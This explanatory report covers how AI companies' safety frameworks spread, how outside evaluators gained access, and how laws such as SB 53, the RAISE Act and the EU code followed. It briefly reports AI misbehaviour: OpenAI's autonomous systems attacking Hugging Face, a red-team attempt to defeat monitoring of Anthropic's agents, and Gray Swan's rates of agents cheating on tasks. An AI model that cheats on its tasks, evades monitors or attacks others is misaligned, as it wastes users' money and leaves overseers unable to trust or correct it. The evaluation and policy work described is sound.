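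### Could insurers enforce AI standards?

Insurers did much to enforce the boiler code. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks they could do the same for AI by requiring developers to meet a safety standard before they can buy cover. He works for a start-up that insures AI risks, so he has a financial interest in the idea, though he did the research before he joined. He proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, like the one that checks nuclear operators' INPO grades. A mutual would make enforcement easier, because federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law as long as they don't organize a boycott.

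So far insurers have instead been withdrawing from AI, as the think tank CSIS describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organizations to check AI systems against auditable standards. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, to whom Trout is responding, doubt that liability insurers would price AI risks in a way that makes developers more careful. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes comparable to the thousands of explosions Hartford could learn from.

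Trout replies that insurers have managed with very little data before. Early nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the government at the time estimated one in every 20,000. But nuclear insurers covered a few familiar designs, and AI models change every few months. The largest developers could also avoid an outside insurer's demands by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout suggests that the government could require developers to carry catastrophe insurance if the industry does not create a mutual voluntarily.

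## Have AI companies copied one another's safety practices?

The safety practice that AI companies have copied most widely is the frontier safety framework, which Anthropic introduced in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a government summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more later joined them. Meta published one in February 2025. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

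Amodei's idea of a race to the top fits this sequence, but the companies may also have been responding to METR, governments or the prospect of new laws.

### What were the companies following?

OpenAI may have been acting on the same advice as Anthropic, rather than following Anthropic's example. METR introduced the concept of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, which fits with Anthropic's founders' recollection that Christiano designed the policy. METR explained why it found such policies promising in a post it dates to 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its own. By then METR had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the first two companies to publish a framework. It later wrote sample frameworks and offered to help any developer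 that wanted one.

The summits explain most of the publication dates. Google DeepMind published its framework in the week before the Seoul meeting. The Seoul signatories promised to publish theirs by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon met that deadline in the first ten days of February, and xAI released a draft.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists six signatories that had not published a framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, Minimax and 01.AI. It adds that IBM had only summarized its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. These eight and the twelve publishers make up all twenty signatories, so every company on METR's list that published a framework had also made the promise to governments. If companies had been copying Anthropic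 to attract staff or customers, the publication dates should have been more scattered, and some non-signatories should have published too. The lack of non-signatories is weaker evidence than the timing, because most of the leading Western developers had signed.

Law probably had less effect on these dates. The European Union's code of practice and California's SB 53 came after most of the frameworks, though companies could see European rules coming in 2024. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework. A covered company that published its first framework in 2026 may have done so to comply, so METR's count of twelve is close to a final tally of voluntary adoption. Companies that already had frameworks have kept changing them, and METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026 alone.

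OpenAI's framework is the best evidence of direct imitation, since it appeared only three months after Anthropic's, when OpenAI had no deadline to meet. But Britain had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so OpenAI was also under some government pressure.

Anthropic's example may have had a larger effect through the governments at Seoul. Under the Seoul text, each company would set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below them. Anthropic had already published a similar policy. As with DuPont and the ozone layer, once one company has accepted a standard, officials can more easily ask others to accept it, and those companies have a weaker case for calling it impossible.

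### Did they copy the thresholds and the promises to stop?

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards when releasing a model | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
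| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Most followers copied more than the format. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all nine elements. Meta, Microsoft and G42 published theirs just before the Paris deadline, so late adopters did not always write less substantive policies, although the record of late joiners in Climate Challenge might have suggested they would. Still, the elements that every company adopted are the least constraining, because a company can promise oversight and regular updates without ever having to give up a product. Of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul, only nine had published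 thresholds by the end of 2025, and only eight had said under what conditions they would stop developing a model.

Some of the thresholds are very similar. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI set its "High" threshold at meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. G42 referred to someone with only introductory biology experience. These companies may have copied one another or received the same advice, but either way they had adopted a specific idea about which abilities should trigger stronger protection.

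Other frameworks are similar only in appearance. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Cohere's framework mainly covered malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code, not catastrophes. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, which suggests a dangerous ability might not count if people could get the same help elsewhere.

### How good are the frameworks?

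Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how developers manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its decisions. They scored each framework on each criterion and gave the supporting passage and their reasons.

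Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. The criteria come from a model framework published earlier in 2025 by a group that included one of the study's authors, and no company had promised to meet it. A company could score low because it had promised little or because SaferAI was asking for something unusual. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so they are more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them is safe.

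Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these leading practices would score 54%, triple the median. At least one competitor had already put each practice in writing, so the gap shows how incomplete the copying has been. Even Anthropic could have gained 20 percentage points by copying its rivals.

The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Governance should be the easiest area to copy because it needs no scientific breakthrough and reveals no trade secrets. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, a role that other high-risk industries have long used. Three companies got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal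 auditors. If a leader's example were enough, these practices should have spread further in two years. They may have spread slowly because an independent risk executive or auditor can delay a product.

The whole industry shared some weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often left it unclear whether a company would pause and who could make it do so. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

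Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors. A company might promise, for example, to hold back a model only if it would add to the danger other companies' models already pose. Once one rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, that kind of promise no longer restricts the other companies much. The least careful company then sets the standard for the rest, which is the opposite of what Anthropic hoped to start.

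### Have companies kept their earlier promises?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework ten months after the deadline. The other eight faced no formal penalty.

The White House had obtained an earlier set of promises in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments on matters such as outside testing, security and marking AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, so the study is better evidence that companies failed to show they had kept their promises than that they broke them.

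The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers were all in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both improved slightly since the July edition, while Anthropic's grade had not changed. Anthropic's two closest rivals were therefore catching up, but the companies at the bottom remained far behind.

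### Where did other companies lead?

Anthropic has not led on every safety practice. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had thresholds for models that manipulate people and models that work against their developers' intentions, but Anthropic's list of tracked dangers included neither.

OpenAI has often been more willing than Anthropic or Google to let METR test its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations METR has carried out in partnership with developers since then. Nine covered an OpenAI model, five covered an Anthropic model (two covered both), and none covered a Google model. But the first, in March 2023, covered both OpenAI and Anthropic models, so neither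 company clearly copied the other.

Anthropic was ahead in letting outsiders examine its internal systems. In October 2025, METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its own models. In March 2026, a METR employee published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI agents. OpenAI agreed to a similar three-week exercise, which METR carried out with help from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and published in October 2026. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

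An evaluator that works with several companies can carry a practice from one to the next, much as INPO's inspectors carry ideas between power plants. It can also recruit several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. No company had to go first, and each could approve which of its private information METR published.

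### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators?

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised much the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside OpenAI.

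Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. The timing and wording support this. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman vowed to give evaluators "employee-like access", the phrase Amodei had used.

But OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details had alarmed the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Evaluators had been asking for this too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem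 arose much earlier in development.

When OpenAI announced its program, it cited the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The program also fits the Accord better than the pledge. The terms below describe METR's work at Anthropic and two of the four assessments at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks, from early December |
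| Access | Described as employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

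In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. At Peach Bottom, the nuclear plant where operators slept on duty, outside engineers and staff interviews revealed what the managers had missed. An evaluator who can speak only to approved people is less likely to hear about such problems.

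The other two agreements have different terms. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work.

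OpenAI's terms have strengths. Transluce takes no payment and will send its full, unredacted findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential, and OpenAI accepted it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). At that time, Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

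The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's commitment prompted Altman's promise, but that OpenAI would probably have admitted some outside assessors anyway because of the Accord and the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's influence may be clearest in the criticism that followed, because journalists and researchers could measure OpenAI's program against a phrase its chief executive had repeated from a competitor. German carmakers gave way within a few years to similar comparisons with Peugeot, but it is too soon to tell whether OpenAI will.

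### What did the evaluators find at Anthropic?

The first serious test of outside access concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI is a plausible cause.

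In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

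METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was close to its private estimate and may have been literally true. But with a threshold of two, the difference between "not yet" and "perhaps already" matters, and only somebody with inside access could have pointed it out.

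METR staff also made their own estimate, working for 11 weeks between August and October and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, read the results as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. In a securities filing that same week, Cotra notes, Anthropic stated only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

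Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a genuine safety concern, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors. The arrangement is the reverse of INPO's, because METR published its judgement of Anthropic but withheld much of the detail, even from other developers.

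*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement when it chooses. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. However, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, and it later published an unwelcome finding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which is some evidence that the ties did not silence it. This does not address Anthropic's power to withdraw access, which nobody has yet tested.

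The rules on publication have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, though Anthropic did not. METR's study of acceleration drew on data about released and unreleased models. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce could not have published the part of such a study that covered unreleased models, though the board's committee would have seen it. If OpenAI accepts terms as open as Anthropic's, its rivals will have better evidence that a company can survive such scrutiny.

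### Do the companies with better policies have better-behaved models?

A company could keep the promises about severe risks in its framework while its models misbehave in other ways. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on the tasks people give them. It covers 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
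|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order does not match the companies' reputations. Anthropic's framework scored highest, and the company has done the most to open itself to evaluators, but its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's framework covers both of Google's models, yet their cheating rates differ far more than Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. How a developer trains a particular model evidently has a large effect on cheating that its written policy does not capture.

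These results come from one set of tests, and the gaps could change with other scenarios. Customers also notice cheating, because an agent that fakes its results wastes their money. OpenAI may therefore have strong commercial reasons to train a model that works honestly, whatever its rivals do, just as chemical companies had their own reasons to prevent accidents. Gray Swan's figures can't show whether any developer has become more careful about harms to third parties, which the frameworks are supposed to prevent.

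## Does voluntary restraint bring regulation closer or put it off?

Once a dozen AI companies had published safety frameworks, a legislator could reasonably conclude either that requiring them by law would cost little, or that companies were already handling the danger and no law was needed. Thomas Lyon made the first argument about DuPont and the ozone layer, and he helped develop an economic model of the second, known as the preemption of regulation.

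### How an offer can head off a law

People who want a law have to learn about the problem, find one another, raise money and lobby. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, show how an industry can take advantage of that expense. Their model has three stages:

1. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot reverse the cut later.
2. The public sees the cut and decides whether to organize. If it does, both sides lobby, and the government may require a further cut.
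3. Companies produce and sell their goods, at a cost that depends on the total cut.

The public does not campaign if

value of the voluntary cut ≥ value of the total cut after a campaign − cost of organizing − cost of lobbying

Suppose each percentage point of pollution removed is worth 1 to the public, and organizing costs 15. The other numbers in this example are also invented, but they change as the model predicts.

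| Voluntary cut | Total cut after a campaign | Cost of organizing and lobbying | Net gain from campaigning | Gain from accepting the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| 35 | 64 | 23 | 41 | 35 |
| 45 | 67 | 22 | 45 | 45 |

The industry has to offer 45 to prevent a campaign. An offer of 35 would match what the public would gain by campaigning against an industry that had done nothing, but a campaign that started from 35 could get more for less effort. With an offer of 45, the companies make a smaller cut than the 60 a law would have required and save the cost of lobbying, while the public gains 45 instead of 35. Both sides are better off, even though the air is dirtier than it would have been under the law.

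### When the public loses from the bargain

That result depends on voluntary action not weakening the public's campaign. In the model, legislators respond to a given amount of lobbying the same way regardless of what companies have already done, and neither side's lobbying much reduces the effect of the other's. But if legislators lost interest once companies had cut pollution by 30, a campaign costing 25 might bring the total cut only to 50. Campaigning would then leave the public with a net gain of 25, so it would accept the 30, even though it would have netted 35 by campaigning if the companies had offered nothing.

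The public can also lose if companies break their commitments after campaigners disband. Maxwell and colleagues assume that a company's cut in pollution is binding, for example because it is built into the company's equipment. But an AI company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, and the public would then have to pay to organize again.

Even the law in the model is weaker than it should be, because each citizen gains only a little from a campaign and would rather leave the work to others, while a few companies each have a lot at stake. A voluntary offer can therefore be better than the likely law and still leave far too much pollution. The model also treats all companies as identical, so it can't show whether the least careful ones improve.

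Companies have their own free-riding problem, since each would prefer that the others exercise the restraint that prevents the law. A company will contribute only if the effort would fail without its contribution. An industry that coordinates can therefore prevent a law that companies acting separately could not. Maxwell and colleagues see this as a reason for competition authorities to allow such coordination, provided that the industry's offer of restraint does not weaken the public's campaign.

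Companies usually offer larger voluntary cuts when organizing for a law costs less. They need not offer any if organizing is very expensive. If it is very cheap, they may decide that a law is coming anyway, give up on voluntary cuts and spend their money fighting the law.

### Did a stronger threat of regulation reduce pollution?

In the 1998 version of the article, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the model on the 17 chemicals that the 33/50 program covered. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. For each American state, they compared releases per dollar of goods shipped with membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They reasoned that residents could organize for a law more easily in states with more members.

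Membership may also depend on pollution, because people who care about the environment may avoid polluted states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables, predicting membership from traits such as education and the Republican share of the vote. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases about 5% below the average. The typical state had about two members per thousand, so the effect was modest. Releases were falling by about 9% of the average a year for other reasons.

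The direction of the result fits the theory, but educated or Democratic states may also have had cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to the threat of a law. Maxwell and colleagues also describe the 17 chemicals as unregulated, although the two that damage the ozone layer were regulated. The results suggest that companies respond to a threat, but they don't show that the response prevented any law.

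### How do voters, activists and officials respond?

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) describes experiments that measured how three groups that can demand environmental rules responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. The groups were voters, government officials, and activists recruited with help from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group.

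Fairly modest voluntary programs made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The response of activists and officials is more worrying, since they know more about policy than most voters and might have recognized a weak offer.

A lone leader should therefore do less to preempt regulation than an industry-wide code. If one company adopts a safeguard, people can see that the others have not and ask why, but no company stands out once all of them have signed a modest code. This is a problem for a race to the top, because each rival that copies the leader also removes a reason to legislate. When 16 AI companies made the same promise at Seoul in 2024, they came closer to the conditions for preemption than Anthropic had on its own in 2023.

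Other experiments have found the opposite effect. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler ran two studies of politically disputed practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Their results suggest that companies' announcements of a change can increase public support for requiring it by law, though the effect depends on people's politics. An announcement may draw attention to a problem people had not thought of as a matter for the law. Most people have probably thought less about AI and biological weapons than about factory pollution, so a first company's warning could also increase support for regulation.

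Both sets of experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether a law followed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models a company that activists can boycott. When a regulator is present in the model, the company restrains itself to prevent regulation, and activists boycott it to make regulation more likely. Restraint and pressure for a law can therefore grow together, so counting pledges and laws would not show which caused which.

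### From company frameworks to law

California provides something close to a test, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, put two AI safety bills before the same governor, Gavin Newsom, a year apart.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a framework. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping to cause mass casualties or comparable harm. This ban went beyond the frameworks because a court could have overruled a company's judgement about what was safe.

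Anthropic asked for changes to the bill in July 2024, including limits on the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of them, and Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Leicht describes Anthropic as the only major company that did not reject the bill outright, though Elon Musk, who owned xAI, publicly supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

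Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, along those lines. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but does not prohibit them from releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, saying the bill would formalize what leading companies already did. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

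New York's RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticized it at the time as too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it advocated for.

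European governments decided to regulate general-purpose AI before most of the frameworks existed. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, three months after Anthropic published its first policy. The Act left details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. By then the drafters could use several companies' frameworks as models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply either way.

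### Did the laws raise the floor or record it?

| | What companies already did | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve had published one by December 2025 | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the regulator and follow it |
| Unacceptable risk | Company decided | Company decides | Company decides | Company decides, but must consider four named dangers |
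| Outside evaluation | Some, on the company's terms | Describe how the company uses it | Describe how the company uses it | Required, with exceptions |
| Reporting serious incidents | No general duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

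The two American laws mostly codified existing practice on safeguards. Developers can keep a weak framework, or weaken a strong one if they publish the change and their reasons. The laws did raise the minimum standard for disclosure. A company with a vague framework, such as xAI, now risks a fine if it ignores what it has published. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to report incidents, which was a new duty even for Anthropic.

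But both laws apply their main requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. This spares start-ups the fixed costs of compliance, but it also exempts careless small developers.

The European code requires more. It covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's policy had left out. The code also applies to some companies that had lagged behind. Mistral, which had not kept its Seoul promise, signed the code, which requires the company to have a framework for its most capable models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

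Anthropic addresses these legal requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. So lawmakers borrowed the idea of a published framework without simply copying the company's own policy.

### What did each company lobby for?

The companies disagreed most about SB 1047 and about federal preemption of state laws.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal preemption | Money for the 2026 elections |
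|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but its own 2026 draft bill would have overridden much state law | $20 million to Public First Action, which favours AI safety rules |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with European or federal agreements instead | Asked for it in 2025 | Its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, which raised $125 million in 2025 |
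| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction | Favoured a national approach | About $65 million for its own political groups, mainly for state races |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse it | Favoured a national approach | No comparable fund |

Two of OpenAI's requests closely resemble the bargain in the preemption model. In March 2025 it proposed that AI companies work voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for relief from state laws. That August it suggested that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or agreed to federal safety testing. The second request might have avoided duplicate paperwork, but under both, cooperation with other governments would have reduced what a state could demand.

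Lobbying budgets were smaller than the election funds. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on all issues including AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Anthropic had spent $720,000 the year before. Its $20 million gift was more than six times its 2025 federal lobbying budget, but less than a sixth of what Leading the Future, which opposes most state AI regulation, had already raised. That group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Attacking him may discourage legislators in other states, whether or not he loses.

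The campaign for federal preemption had produced little legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

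In exchange for freezing state laws on AI development, the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires regular audits, so the bill could have set a stricter minimum for these four companies while preventing states from going further. House Democrats rejected it within hours. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

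### When the government withdrew Anthropic's models

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that safety discussions had made little progress in the federal government, which had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth. Four months later, the government forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to submit advanced models for up to 30 days of government review before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order focused on cyberattacks and other national security threats, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

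On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality on that scale. The department relied on its power over exports, which, according to Lawfare, it had never before enforced to control access to an AI model.

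About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, saying appropriate safeguards were in place (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Anthropic's support for regulation evidently gave it little control over how the government regulated. Amodei had proposed a system that depended on tests by qualified outsiders. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department instead acted under an unpublished order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether the law allows the government to decide who may use an AI system. Conner writes that the federal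 review framework was still unpublished in October, leaving unclear even which models it covered.

The order still seems to have changed a rival's behaviour faster than any company's example had. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group vetted by the government. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing that is voluntary in name only. But companies can't read the standard, so they can't learn good practice from it, and outsiders can't check whether the government applies it evenly. If Anthropic's warning about Mythos led to the order, other developers may also have learned to say less about what their models can do.

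### What best explains the laws that passed?

Frontier companies supplied much of the form of recent AI rules. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European code all require a written safety framework, a kind of document that hardly existed before 2023, and companies had shown that they could write one and stay in business. A company with no advanced models would have had trouble proving that. But Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because it didn't invent the idea and other companies also put it into practice.

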